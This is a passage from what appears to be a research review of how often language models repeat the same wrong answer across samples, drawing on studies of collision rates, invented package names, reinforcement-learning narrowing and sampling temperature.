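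The other four models come from two families, neither of which has a switch for turning reasoning on or off. The Olmo models, from the Allen Institute for AI, always reason, and the Google Gemma models tested here never do.

| Model | Reasoning | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-Think-7B | Yes | 0.480 | 0.662 | 0.624 |
| Olmo-3-Think-32B | Yes | 0.707 | 0.718 | 0.730 |
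| Gemma-3-12B | No | 0.408 | 0.620 | 0.631 |
| Gemma-3-27B | No | 0.441 | 0.722 | 0.640 |

Althoubi predicted in advance that reasoning models would have rates above 0.45 on MATH-500 and that the others would have rates below it. This held for all eight combinations of model and mode. Althoubi also predicted that Olmo-3-Think-7B would have a higher rate than Gemma-3-27B on each of the two multiple-choice sets, and both predictions failed. Differences between model families can be as large as the effect of reasoning. Qwen3-32B's rate on MATH-500 was 0.487 with reasoning on, which was 0.19 higher than with reasoning off and 0.22 lower than the rate of the Olmo model of the same size.

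### Do larger models repeat their errors more?

Tan and colleagues compared five sizes of Qwen2.5 and four of Llama 3 on science exam questions from SciQ and trivia questions from TriviaQA. Under their stricter test, an error is self-consistent only if all 15 samples repeat the model's first wrong answer. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more.

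Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of what larger models get wrong. For example, if a small model makes 100 self-consistent errors and 400 others, while a large one makes 100 of each, the share rises from 20% to 50% even though the number of self-consistent errors stays the same. Comparing samples can catch the other errors, but larger models already make fewer of those.

A steady count of self-consistent errors across model sizes doesn't show that the same errors persist. The test is so strict that an error can change category without being corrected. For example, a wrong answer with probability 0.9 will usually count as inconsistent, while one with probability 0.99 will usually count as self-consistent. Larger models may well correct many of the old self-consistent errors while making some inconsistent errors self-consistent. To separate these two changes, one would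 have to follow individual questions from one model size to the next.

Althoubi's collision rates are more mixed. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B had a lower rate than Qwen3-8B on all five question sets. With reasoning on, its rate was lower on three sets and higher on two. But the larger Olmo and Gemma models had higher rates than the smaller ones on every set in the table above. None of these comparisons is limited to problems that both models got wrong, so the mix of problems could account for some of the differences. The type of question could matter too, since SciQ and TriviaQA mostly test recall, while the mathematics sets require calculation. These results are not enough to conclude that larger models generally concentrate their errors more.

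Self-consistent errors also seem fairly specific to each model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% match between models that Kim and colleagues found on multiple-choice questions. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, and each question had just three wrong options. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those Llama got right, and a match required Llama to give the same wrong answer in every sample.

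### Factual questions asked 100 times

Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. They asked a model each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped the answers with identical text, and checked whether the most frequent answer was right.

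For every model tested this way, more frequent answers were more often right. The relationship was closest for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, whose accuracy was roughly equal to frequency. The paper gives no collision rate, but we can estimate a minimum if we assume that accuracy equals frequency across the whole range. An answer that appears in 60 of 100 samples would then be wrong about 40% of the time, and when it is wrong, at least 36% of pairs of samples would give the same wrong answer. An answer that appears in 90 of 100 samples would be wrong about 10% of the time, and in those cases at least 81% of pairs would match.

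This calculation doesn't work for the other OpenAI models in the test, because their answer frequencies matched their accuracy less closely. GPT-4o-mini answered 90.5% of the questions incorrectly and only 8.6% correctly. Its most frequent answer was therefore presumably wrong for the great majority of questions, but we can't tell how often it repeated those answers without the frequencies.

Matching identical text treats "23 October" and "October 23" as different answers, so it understates how often a model gives the same answer. SimpleQA's question writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI models was wrong. This selects for harder questions, so frequent wrong answers are probably more common here than in everyday use. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the reference answers have problems, which could explain a large share of the apparent errors among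 answers that appear in nearly every sample.

### Package names that don't exist

The same behaviour occurs in ordinary work when models invent software packages. Most programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). A model writing code sometimes includes a package that doesn't exist.

*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024) studied how often language models invent package names when writing code. The researchers generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models, according to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). On average, 5.2% of the packages in code from commercial models were invented, compared with 21.7% in code from open-source models. The software security company Socket reports that the models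 invented more than 205,000 different names in total.

A follow-up experiment found that the names are not random, though that total might suggest they are. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. IT Brew and Socket both report that 43% of the invented names came back in all ten reruns. Socket adds that 39% never came back, which leaves 18% that came back in some reruns but not others.

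So the invented names fall mostly into two groups, one very stable and one very unstable. If the chance of producing a given name were instead spread evenly between 0 and 1 across names, only about 17% of the names the researchers found would recur in all ten reruns, and fewer than 2% would recur in none. These percentages take into account that names with a high chance of being produced are more likely to be found in the first place. Both observed figures are far higher.

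The 43% counts only the invented names that came back in all ten reruns. That is a stricter test than a match between two samples, so the figure isn't a wrong-answer collision rate. Names in the middle group came back in one to nine of the ten reruns, so an invented name would reappear in a single new run between 45% and 59% of the time. This range isn't exactly a collision rate either, because it includes reruns in which the model invented nothing. The chance of a repeat would be higher among reruns that did contain an invention. A piece of code can also contain several packages, so two answers can share an invented name and still differ.

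This repetition creates a security risk because attackers can predict which names a model is likely to invent. An attacker can register a malicious package under one of those names and wait for someone to install it, a practice known as slopsquatting. Spracklen and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, so unlike most of the evidence on repeated sampling, it has been peer reviewed.

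Newer models still invent package names. In October 2026, an Open Source Security Foundation conference included a talk on a replication with five more recent models, among them Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. The talk's summary (OpenSSF, 2026) gives invention rates from 4.62% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 6.10% for GPT-5.4-mini over 199,845 prompts, close to the original average for commercial models. However, the same rate could come from a few invented names that recur many times or from thousands that each appear once, so these rates don't show how often wrong answers match.

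### Repetition in the leading models of late 2026

Althoubi's models have at most 32 billion parameters, and the SimpleQA results are for models from 2024. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) is more recent and includes leading models of late 2026, but its questions have many right answers. Parikh gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", each with an instruction to reply in one word. Each model received almost every prompt eight times, at a requested temperature of 1.0. Any tree is a right answer, so the test counts no errors. It measures how much models repeat themselves when the question doesn't favor any one answer.

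Most of the models often repeat the same answers. Across all the models, "oak" made up 95% of the trees and "hammer" 95% of the tools. For the prompt "Pick a word", 46% of the answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. Answers varied more in categories with no obvious example. The most common virtue, honesty, made up only 23% of the answers in its category, and the most common reptile 27%.

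Those figures pool many models, but Parikh also reports, for each model, the number of different answers divided by the number of runs. Multiplying this ratio by eight gives the average number of different answers in eight runs. An average of 1 would mean that the model always gave the same answer in all eight.

| Model | Different answers in eight runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 |
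| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.6 |
| Phi-4 | 5.0 |

The newest models from the largest companies are all near the bottom of the range, but repetition can vary between models from the same company. DeepSeek V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while the later V3.2 did so in seven.

Models also tend to give the same answers months later. Parikh ran 41 of the models on 31 of the prompts in July and again in September and October. The most common answer changed in only two categories, and the overall distribution of answers changed about as much as it would between two random halves of the same runs. Waiting a few months before asking the same model again therefore adds little variety, at least for prompts like these.

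The census also gives some support to Althoubi's result on reasoning, over a wider range of models. Parikh tested 25 models that let users switch reasoning off, and scored how unusual each model's answers were compared with those of all the other models. For 22 of the 25, the answers were more conventional at the default reasoning setting than with reasoning off. On average, they were about 1.5 times as likely to be answers that other models gave. These scores measure agreement with other models rather than how often a model repeats its own answers, but across the whole census, models with more conventional answers also tended to give fewer different ones.

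None of these results can be used to estimate how often wrong answers match. Gemma-3-27B, which both Parikh and Althoubi tested, gave only about 1.5 different answers in eight runs of Parikh's prompts, close to the figures for the newest models. Yet fewer than half of its pairs of wrong answers on MATH-500 matched, even though Althoubi sampled at a lower temperature, which should if anything produce more repetition. A model that almost always names the same tree can still make many different mistakes in algebra, so we can't infer from the low numbers for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 how often their errors on hard questions would match.

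## Why do separate samples settle on the same wrong answer?

Independent samples repeat an error when one wrong answer has a large share of the model's answer distribution. This can happen even though the model words its reasoning differently in almost every sample. Researchers understand fairly well how different chains of reasoning can end in the same wrong answer, but they are much less certain why a model prefers one particular mistake.

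### How one false step becomes one wrong number

A driver travels 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns along the same road at 60 km/h. What is her average speed for the whole trip? The trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes one, so she covers 120 km in three hours, an average of 40 km/h. The natural mistake is to average the two speeds, which gives 45 km/h. That would be right only if she spent equal time at each speed.

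The wording of the problem makes some methods more likely than others. Two speeds next to the word "average" suggest adding them and halving the total. Suppose that 60% of a model's chains begin by averaging the speeds and 40% by working out the times. (All the probabilities in this example are invented.)

Chains that average the speeds can differ in every sentence. In one chain, the model adds 30 and 60 and divides by two. In another, it gives 45 as the midpoint, and in a third it restates the whole problem first. But all contain the same false step, and the rest of the calculation is so easy that nearly all of them end at 45.

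The probabilities of these chains then add up on a single value. If 95% of the chains that average the speeds reach 45, that answer has a probability of 0.57. If 90% of the chains that work out the times reach 40, the right answer has a probability of 0.36. The remaining 0.07 comes from slips in arithmetic, which might spread over seven other numbers at 0.01 each. The wrong-answer collision rate is then

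$$\frac{0.57^2 + 7 \times 0.01^2}{0.64^2} \approx 0.79$$

A high collision rate requires both a likely false step and chains that get from that step to the same final number. Suppose the false step came at the start of a longer problem, with ten steps left. If the model performed each of those steps correctly 95% of the time, only 60% of the chains with the false step would reach the same wrong number, and two such chains would both reach it 36% of the time. If the model performed each step correctly 99% of the time, two such chains would both reach it 82% of the time. More reliable calculation therefore makes samples that share a mistake of method more likely to give the same wrong answer.

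This could help explain why wrong answers scatter most on AIME, where solutions are long, and why Althoubi found higher collision rates with reasoning mode on. Both are conjectures, because testing them would require finding the first false step in each chain.

Multiple-choice questions can also merge different mistakes into the same wrong answer. If the driving problem offered 40, 45, 50 and 55 as options, a chain that reached 46 through an arithmetic slip might well end in 45, the nearest option. On an open-ended version, 46 would remain a separate wrong answer.

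### When does a chain's answer become fixed?

In the driving problem, the choice of method largely determines the answer well before the model writes it. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports evidence consistent with this, based on 64 samples for each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions. The samples came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model without a reasoning mode.

For each sample, Bahuguna took the probabilities at the point where the model wrote its option letter, and compared that letter's probability with that of the next most likely letter. The *answer margin* is the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities, measured in nats. A margin of one nat means the chosen letter was about 2.7 times as likely as the next one, and each further nat multiplies that ratio by about 2.7.

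If samples differed because of chance at the final letter, those that disagree with the most common answer to their question should have small margins. Instead, their median margin was at least 20.4 nats, or odds of about 780 million to one, and at least 75.5% of them had a margin above 10 nats. The median is a lower bound because the provider returned only the five most likely tokens, which sometimes left out the other letters. Bahuguna had set a threshold of 15 nats in advance and tested it once, on 69 questions that no earlier analysis had used.

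This shows that, for this model, samples rarely differ because of a random choice at the answer letter, so the differences must arise earlier, in the chain. It doesn't show how much earlier, and Bahuguna calls early commitment an inference. A chain might switch between options until its second-last sentence, settle on option C there, and then repeat the letter. The margin would be just as large as if the chain had settled on C in its first line.

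Other work suggests that a few places in a chain matter most. Bahuguna, Thoria and colleagues (2026) looked for a point in the chain after which the model's uncertainty about its next tokens no longer helps to predict failure. They found such a point in 14 of 23 combinations of model and dataset. *BODHI* (Saha, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 paper, *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, for the finding that about 20% of tokens account for most of the meaningful variation between chains. These *forking tokens* are the ones where the model is least certain what to write next.

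But the step that starts a shared error may not look like a fork. If a model takes the same wrong step 95% of the time, there is little uncertainty at that point, and a search for uncertain tokens would miss it. The work on forks is therefore better at explaining why chains diverge than why they agree on a mistake.

### What "attractor" does and doesn't imply

In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state that a system approaches from many starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. In the term "shared-attractor error", the word means only that many paths end in one place. Most chains in the driving problem start with a method that leads to 45, but nothing pulls them towards that answer. The term also doesn't imply that the model stores the wrong answer in advance.

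Testing whether wrong answers attract chains in the stronger sense would require disturbing a chain partway through and checking whether it still reached the same answer. Bahuguna describes an experiment that comes close, in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut off chains from reasoning models and had the models write new endings. Chains that had been right reached their original answer again more often than chains that had been wrong, in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

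Wrong answers therefore seem less stable than right ones on average. But many of the wrong chains presumably had answers that were rare to begin with, which a new ending would seldom reproduce. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.9 might be as stable as a right one. The idea that popular wrong answers attract chains in the stronger sense is still a conjecture.

### Where the favourite mistakes might come from

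Training data is one possible cause. A language model first learns by predicting the next token in a very large collection of text. If many solutions in that text wrongly average two speeds, the model becomes likely to repeat the mistake on similar problems. Text without false reasoning can have a similar effect. If a question copies a famous puzzle but changes one number, the famous answer may still be the most likely continuation. All the samples come from the same model, so either tendency would affect all of them.

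*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for the idea that the task of predicting text leads to systematic errors. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for this. The evidence that the training task shapes errors in general is good, but it is still a conjecture that the task explains the particular wrong answers that models repeat on GPQA or AIME. Showing this would require connecting a repeated answer to specific training text, or changing the text and seeing whether the answer changed.

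Comparisons between models give mixed evidence on whether misconceptions in widely used text are the main cause. If they are, models trained on similar text should make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that models often do on multiple-choice questions, but self-consistent errors seemed fairly specific to each model under Tan and colleagues' strict test. Shared text may explain part of a model's preference for one wrong answer, and the rest may be particular to that model.

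Plausible distractors, the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, are another likely source of shared wrong answers. Bahuguna notes that GPQA's distractors were designed to be tempting. A good distractor is often the result of a natural mistake, so samples that make this mistake choose the same option. Collision rates on multiple-choice questions are high even after correction for chance, which suggests that distractors matter, but the position of an option can also attract answers. Distractors also can't explain repeated errors on open-ended questions.

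A more mathematical proposal starts from the idea that only a few wrong tokens are plausible at any given point. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A model of errors in transformers*, studied long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list or multiplying large numbers. At each step, a model uses a mechanism called attention to weigh the earlier tokens. Raju and Netrapalli propose that small errors in attention build up as the task gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total error crosses a threshold. From this they derive a formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$:

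$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2}, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function and $\gamma$ is its incomplete version. The parameter $r$ is a noise rate per token, and $q$ is the number of directions the error can go. Raju and Netrapalli interpret $q$ as roughly the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. When $q$ is 2, the formula becomes $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. With a noise rate of 0.0001, accuracy would then be 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200.

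Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, using about 200,000 different prompts. The formula fitted most of the results well, with small values of $q$, but failed completely for plain addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They suspect that the model used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths. The formula did fit once their prompt forced the model to use a single algorithm.

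If only two or three wrong tokens compete with the right one, samples that go wrong at the same point should often write the same wrong token. But the experiments don't test this, because they measure accuracy across different prompts rather than repeated errors on one prompt. The theory also treats the model's output as a fixed function of its input, so it assumes that errors repeat. Even the small value of $q$ depends on the assumption, in the formula above, that the variance of the error grows with the square of the length. Raju and Netrapalli report that a version in which the variance grows in proportion to the length fits about as well but gives larger values of $q$.

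Having few plausible wrong tokens at each step also doesn't guarantee few wrong answers. If two wrong digits are plausible at each place in a 50-digit sum, a single wrong digit could produce 100 different totals. The results suggest that few wrong tokens are plausible at each step, but it is only a conjecture that this makes whole answers match.

### Does later training narrow the paths?

After a reasoning model has learned to predict text, developers commonly train it further using *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model attempts questions with checkable answers, and the training makes chains of reasoning that end in right answers more likely. The standard reward depends on whether each attempt is right, not on how varied the attempts are, so a model could earn a high reward by using the same few methods every time.

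This training seems to make models' choices more concentrated. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) reports that entropy generally falls during training with GRPO, a standard version of the method. But a fall in average token entropy could mean only that the model now writes in one style. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) warns that this average combines correct reasoning chains with incorrect ones, and reasoning with formatting.

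Saha and colleagues tried to separate differences in wording from differences in reasoning. They collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME problems from leading models and divided them into steps. A language model then merged steps that meant the same thing, which produced a tree of solutions for each problem. Each branch marks a point where correct solutions diverge.

They then compared Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B, which they had already trained to imitate another model's solutions, before and after training with rewards. Each version wrote 128 continuations of each of the same 200 partial solutions. The table gives the average changes after this training, with continuations grouped by meaning.

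| Change after training with rewards | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations in the largest group | +3.3 percentage points | +7.0 percentage points |
| Number of different groups | −2.3 | −8.0 |
| Entropy over the groups | −0.17 | −0.43 |

The changes in Qwen3-8B are modest, but all the 95% intervals for both models exclude zero. The changes go beyond wording. In a separate test on four models, those trained with rewards had stronger preferences between steps that differed in meaning, and in three of the four this effect was larger than the effect for steps that differed only in wording.

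A maze experiment shows more clearly how this narrowing hurts performance. Qwen3-8B solved 7.6% of 500 mazes before training with rewards and 13.0% afterwards. When Saha and colleagues blocked all moves into walls, the earlier version solved 62.6% and the later one only 39.2%. Training with rewards had taught the model to avoid walls but had also reduced the variety of routes it tried, so it did worse than the earlier version once neither could hit a wall.

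Training with rewards narrowed the range of next steps that these two models sampled in mathematics. Whether it also increases repeated errors is conjecture, because the trees contain only correct solutions and the measurements concern the next step rather than the final answer. It could even reduce repeated errors, since a narrower set of paths might leave out a common false step. When Saha and colleagues inserted an irrelevant step from another problem into a partial solution, models trained with rewards still reached the right answer more often than their counterparts, by 4 to 29 percentage points across four models. Althoubi's comparison doesn't settle the question either, because the model's parameters were the same with reasoning on and off.

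However, GRPO may leave the most consistent errors uncorrected. It scores each attempt relative to the average score of a group of attempts at the same question. If every attempt gives the same wrong answer, every score equals the average, and the question provides no signal for changing the model. This follows from how the method works, but how many shared errors survive for this reason is unknown. Some may disappear as the model learns from other questions.

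*Not All Entropy Is Equal* cites a 2025 study which found that training with rewards mainly makes a model better at using reasoning paths it could already take. If so, the wrong answers that samples share would date from earlier training. Other researchers dispute parts of this account, and none of this work compares the wrong answers a model repeats before training with rewards to those it repeats afterward.

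### Do favourite answers and independent samples explain all the agreement?

If samples really are independent, a model's tendency to favour certain wrong answers should be enough to produce the observed agreement, whatever causes that tendency. Zhang and colleagues tested this by comparing different batches of 32 or 50 samples for the same question.

They first chose a batch in which the most common answer was wrong and recorded its agreement. They then used the other batches for the same question to estimate how often the model was right and how often it gave each wrong answer. Leaving out the chosen batch meant that its own answers couldn't affect the prediction of its agreement.

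They then simulated batches of the same size, drawing every answer independently from the estimated probabilities. They kept only the simulated batches whose most common answer was wrong, and compared their average agreement with the average in the real ones:

$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated batches with a wrong winner}}{\text{average agreement in real batches with a wrong winner}}$$

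A ratio of 1 means that independent sampling from a model with favourite answers explains all the agreement, while a ratio well below 1 means that the samples agree more than the estimated preferences predict.

Zhang and colleagues tested five open-weight models, three from the Qwen family and two from Gemma, with 9 to 122 billion parameters. Each model answered the GPQA-Diamond questions and 200 AIME problems in four batches of 32 samples per question, at temperature 0.7 and always with the same prompt. The ratio was between 1.001 and 1.056 in all ten combinations of model and question set.

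A bias in the method pushes the ratios slightly above 1. Each estimate rests on only 96 samples, which tends to make the favourite answers look slightly more common than they are. When Zhang and colleagues applied the same procedure to artificial data they knew to be independent, they got an excess within 0.01 of the original in every case.

This result depends on the model favouring particular wrong answers to each question. In another simulation, Zhang and colleagues kept the model's accuracy on each question but spread its wrong answers evenly over the possible options. According to their published figures, this produced only about 43% to 67% of the real agreement. For GPT-4.1 on AIME, using one set of preferences for all questions reproduced only about 16% of the agreement, compared with 69% when each question had its own set.

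Zhang and colleagues show that, for the open-weight models, favourite answers and independent sampling are enough to explain the agreement. The check is useful, but the result is expected, because if all the samples come from the same model, prompt and settings, some of them should predict the agreement among the others. A low ratio would have been surprising, because it would have pointed to a hidden link between samples in the same batch.

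### Why the GPT-4.1 results look different

Zhang and colleagues also applied their method to Ding's published data for three GPT-4.1 models, in batches of 50. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA-Diamond and 59% to 78% on AIME.

| Model and prompt style | Ratio on GPQA-Diamond | Batches per question | Ratio on AIME | Batches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, direct question | 0.915 | 2.5 | 0.687 | 2.5 |
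| GPT-4.1-mini, step by step | 0.927 | 2.4 | 0.726 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, direct question | 0.806 | 6.7 | 0.586 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, direct question | 0.902 | 2.5 | 0.781 | 2.5 |

Differences between the batches' prompts are a more likely explanation for these ratios than GPT-4.1's samples influencing one another. Ding's data came from 53 people on a graduate course, who each wrote their own prompts. The files don't record the temperature or the exact version of the model. Two batches for the same question could therefore come from different answer distributions.

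Suppose the model answers 12 in 80% of samples from one person's prompt and 15 in 80% of samples from another's. Agreement is then about 80% in every batch. But if the simulation combines equal numbers of batches from the two people, it gives each of these answers a probability of only about 40%. In simulated batches of 50, the most common answer would have about 45% of the samples. The ratio would be about 0.56, even though every sample was independent of the others.

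The table gives some support to this explanation, though Zhang and colleagues don't point this out. GPT-4.1-mini with a direct question has by far the most batches per question and the lowest ratio on both question sets. Combining more people's prompts would tend to flatten the estimated preferences in this way. But this is one model with one style of prompt, and its batches came from three separate parts of Ding's collection, so something else could have lowered the ratio.

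Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by letting the favourite answers vary from batch to batch in the simulation. On AIME, the ratio rose to between 1.38 and 2.10, so differences between batches could account for all the missing agreement. But the simulation doesn't model those differences accurately, since it produces up to about twice the real agreement. On GPQA-Diamond, the ratio was between 0.85 and 1.01. The smaller gap there makes sense because, with only four fixed options, different prompts are less likely to produce different favourites.

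The different prompts seem the most likely cause, but other explanations remain possible. GPT-4.1 differs from the open-weight models in its training and probably in its size, and each group of models appears in only one kind of dataset. Zhang and colleagues also mention dependence between samples in the same batch, but Bay and Yearick found almost none in their log of a small Llama model. A fairly cheap way to test the prompt explanation would be to sample a GPT-4.1 model repeatedly with a single prompt and see whether the ratio rises to about 1.

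Even a ratio of 1 wouldn't show where the favourite answers come from. The simulation takes each question's favourites from the data and checks only whether independent samples would then agree as often as real ones do. The result would be the same whether a favourite came from a misconception in the training text, a tempting distractor or later training. It would also be the same if the answer key was wrong and the favourite was correct.

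To separate these causes, researchers would have to change one at a time. They could replace a popular distractor with a less tempting one and see whether the wrong answers become more varied. Much of what they need to test the effect of later training already exists, because Saha and colleagues trained matching versions of the same models with and without rewards. Sampling final answers from both versions, on problems that both get wrong, would show whether training with rewards raises the wrong-answer collision rate.

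## How does temperature change the rate?

Temperature changes the probabilities of a model's possible answers. If the answer is a single token, a higher temperature makes wrong answers match less often but never changes which answer is most probable. If the answer comes after a chain of reasoning, a higher temperature can also change which answer is most probable, for better or worse. These effects follow from the formula for temperature, and experiments support some of them, but no experiment seems to have measured how often wrong answers match at each of several temperatures.

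### Answers of one token

At each step, the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The software converts the scores into probabilities, where $T$ is the temperature:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the model's own probabilities are unchanged. Any other temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots.

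Suppose the answer is a single token, such as an option letter. At $T = 1$, wrong answer A has probability 0.5, the right answer 0.3 and wrong answer B 0.2.

| Temperature | Wrong A | Right | Wrong B | Wrong-answer collision rate | Chance that two samples give the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

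The collision rate falls as the temperature rises, but A is the most likely answer in every row. Raising probabilities to the same positive power never changes their order, so A would lead at any temperature, and a large enough vote would always return this wrong answer. At very high temperatures, the collision rate would approach 0.5, the minimum with two wrong answers.

Raising the temperature barely changes which option letter a model gives when it strongly favors one. Bahuguna found that in samples that disagreed with the most common answer, the model still favored the letter it gave by a median of at least 20.4 nats. Doubling the temperature would halve a 20.4-nat margin to 10.2 nats, which still means odds of about 27,000 to one. If temperature changes such answers, it must do so mostly by changing the reasoning that comes before the letter.

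*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) proposes that a self-consistent model should give the same answer in a high share of its samples even at high temperatures. This is a reasonable test of stability, but a model that assigns a high probability to a wrong answer would also pass it.

### Answers at the end of a chain

Suppose that the model's first token determines its method, and that the model carries out that method without error. One first token has probability 0.4 and leads to a wrong answer, and three others have probability 0.2 each and all lead to the right answer.

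At $T = 1$, the right answer has probability 0.6 and the wrong answer has 0.4. At $T = 0.5$, the squared probabilities are 0.16 for the first token and 0.04 for each of the other three, so the wrong answer has probability 0.16/0.28, or 0.57, and the right answer has 0.43. A vote over many samples would therefore return the right answer at $T = 1$ and the wrong one at $T = 0.5$. The two answers are equally likely at $T \approx 0.63$, where the first token is three times as likely as each of the others.

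The four tokens rank in the same order at both temperatures, but the answers change order because the right answer's probability is the sum of three tokens' probabilities. Raising the temperature shifts probability from an answer with one very likely route to an answer with many moderately likely routes.

If the single likely token led to the right answer and the other three led to the same wrong one, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would switch the majority from the right answer to the wrong one. If the likely token led to one wrong answer and the other three to another, the collision rate would rise slightly, from 0.51 at $T = 0.5$ to 0.56 at $T = 2$. So a higher temperature doesn't always make wrong answers more varied when the model reasons in steps.

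Longer chains add another complication, because the software applies temperature to each token separately. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, write the resulting probability of a whole sequence $y$ of $N$ tokens as

$$P_T(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{P(y_i \mid y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})^{1/T}}{Z(y_1,\ldots,y_{i-1})}$$

Here $Z$ is the rescaling factor at each step, and it depends on what the model has written so far. Slocum and colleagues point out that this dependence can change how whole sequences rank by probability, which wouldn't happen if complete sequences were rescaled instead.

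Changing the temperature can change which chain of tokens is most probable, even before one adds up the chains that share an answer. Suppose that at $T = 1$ a chain begins with token X 60% of the time and then splits evenly between two endings, so each X chain has probability 0.30. It begins with Y the other 40% of the time and then takes one ending 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, so the main Y chain has probability 0.36 and is the most probable. At $T = 0.5$, the main Y chain falls to about 0.30, while each X chain rises to about 0.35. The lower temperature raises the probability of X at the first step but leaves the even split between its endings unchanged.

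### New errors at high temperature

A model's vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and nearly all of them are unsuitable at any point in a text. Each unsuitable token may have a tiny probability, but a high temperature raises the smallest probabilities by the largest factor.

Suppose we add 1,000 nonsense tokens to the one-token example, each with a probability of 0.00001 at $T = 1$. Together they have 1% of the probability, and the three original answers share the other 99% in the same proportions as before. At $T = 2$, the nonsense tokens have 65%. The wrong-answer collision rate falls from 0.58 to 0.04 because most errors are now spread across the nonsense tokens, but accuracy also falls from 30% to 11%, and A is still the most probable answer.

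A low collision rate at a high temperature may therefore mean only that new, random errors outnumber those that also occur at lower temperatures. Determining whether the shared error has weakened requires comparing the share of samples that give the most common wrong answer with the share that give the right answer.

The risk grows with the length of the chain. If each token had a 0.1% chance of sending the reasoning off course, 18% of 200-token chains would go wrong. At 1% per token, 87% would. Slocum and colleagues observed something similar in short stories by a version of Mistral-7B they had trained on human preferences. At a temperature of 1.4, the stories varied more but contained many strings that weren't words.

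Many programs limit this damage by discarding unlikely tokens before sampling. A setting called min_p, for instance, removes every token whose probability is below a chosen fraction of the top token's. With that fraction at 0.03, it would remove all 1,000 nonsense tokens from the example. Two experiments at the same temperature can therefore give quite different results if they treat unlikely tokens differently.

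### Why answers vary at temperature zero

The formula would require dividing by zero at $T = 0$, so the software instead takes the highest-scoring token at every step. Repeated runs should then be identical, so every error should be self-consistent.

In practice, the runs can differ because of rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the answer may then diverge.

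*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) identifies routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, as another source of variation. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two remedies, calculating with higher precision and using calculation routines whose results don't depend on the batch. It credits the second to Thinking Machines Lab (2025).

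How much repeated runs vary at temperature zero depends heavily on the task and the set-up. Ali collected 48,000 multiple-choice answers from 24 models twice at temperature zero, using software settings meant to make the output repeatable, and only six of the chosen options differed. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) compared repeated runs of Gemma-3-27B as an agent that uses software tools and found an agreement score of 0.91 at temperature zero. An agent acts in several steps, so an early difference can affect every later step.

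Models that users reach through a provider's server may vary more. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) repeated a test of model capacity five times on each of ten such models. Nine offered no control over temperature. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran at temperature zero, yet its runs agreed with each other no more often than the other models' runs did, and its five results had the widest spread. This is only one model on one test, but it shows that temperature zero doesn't guarantee repeatable output.

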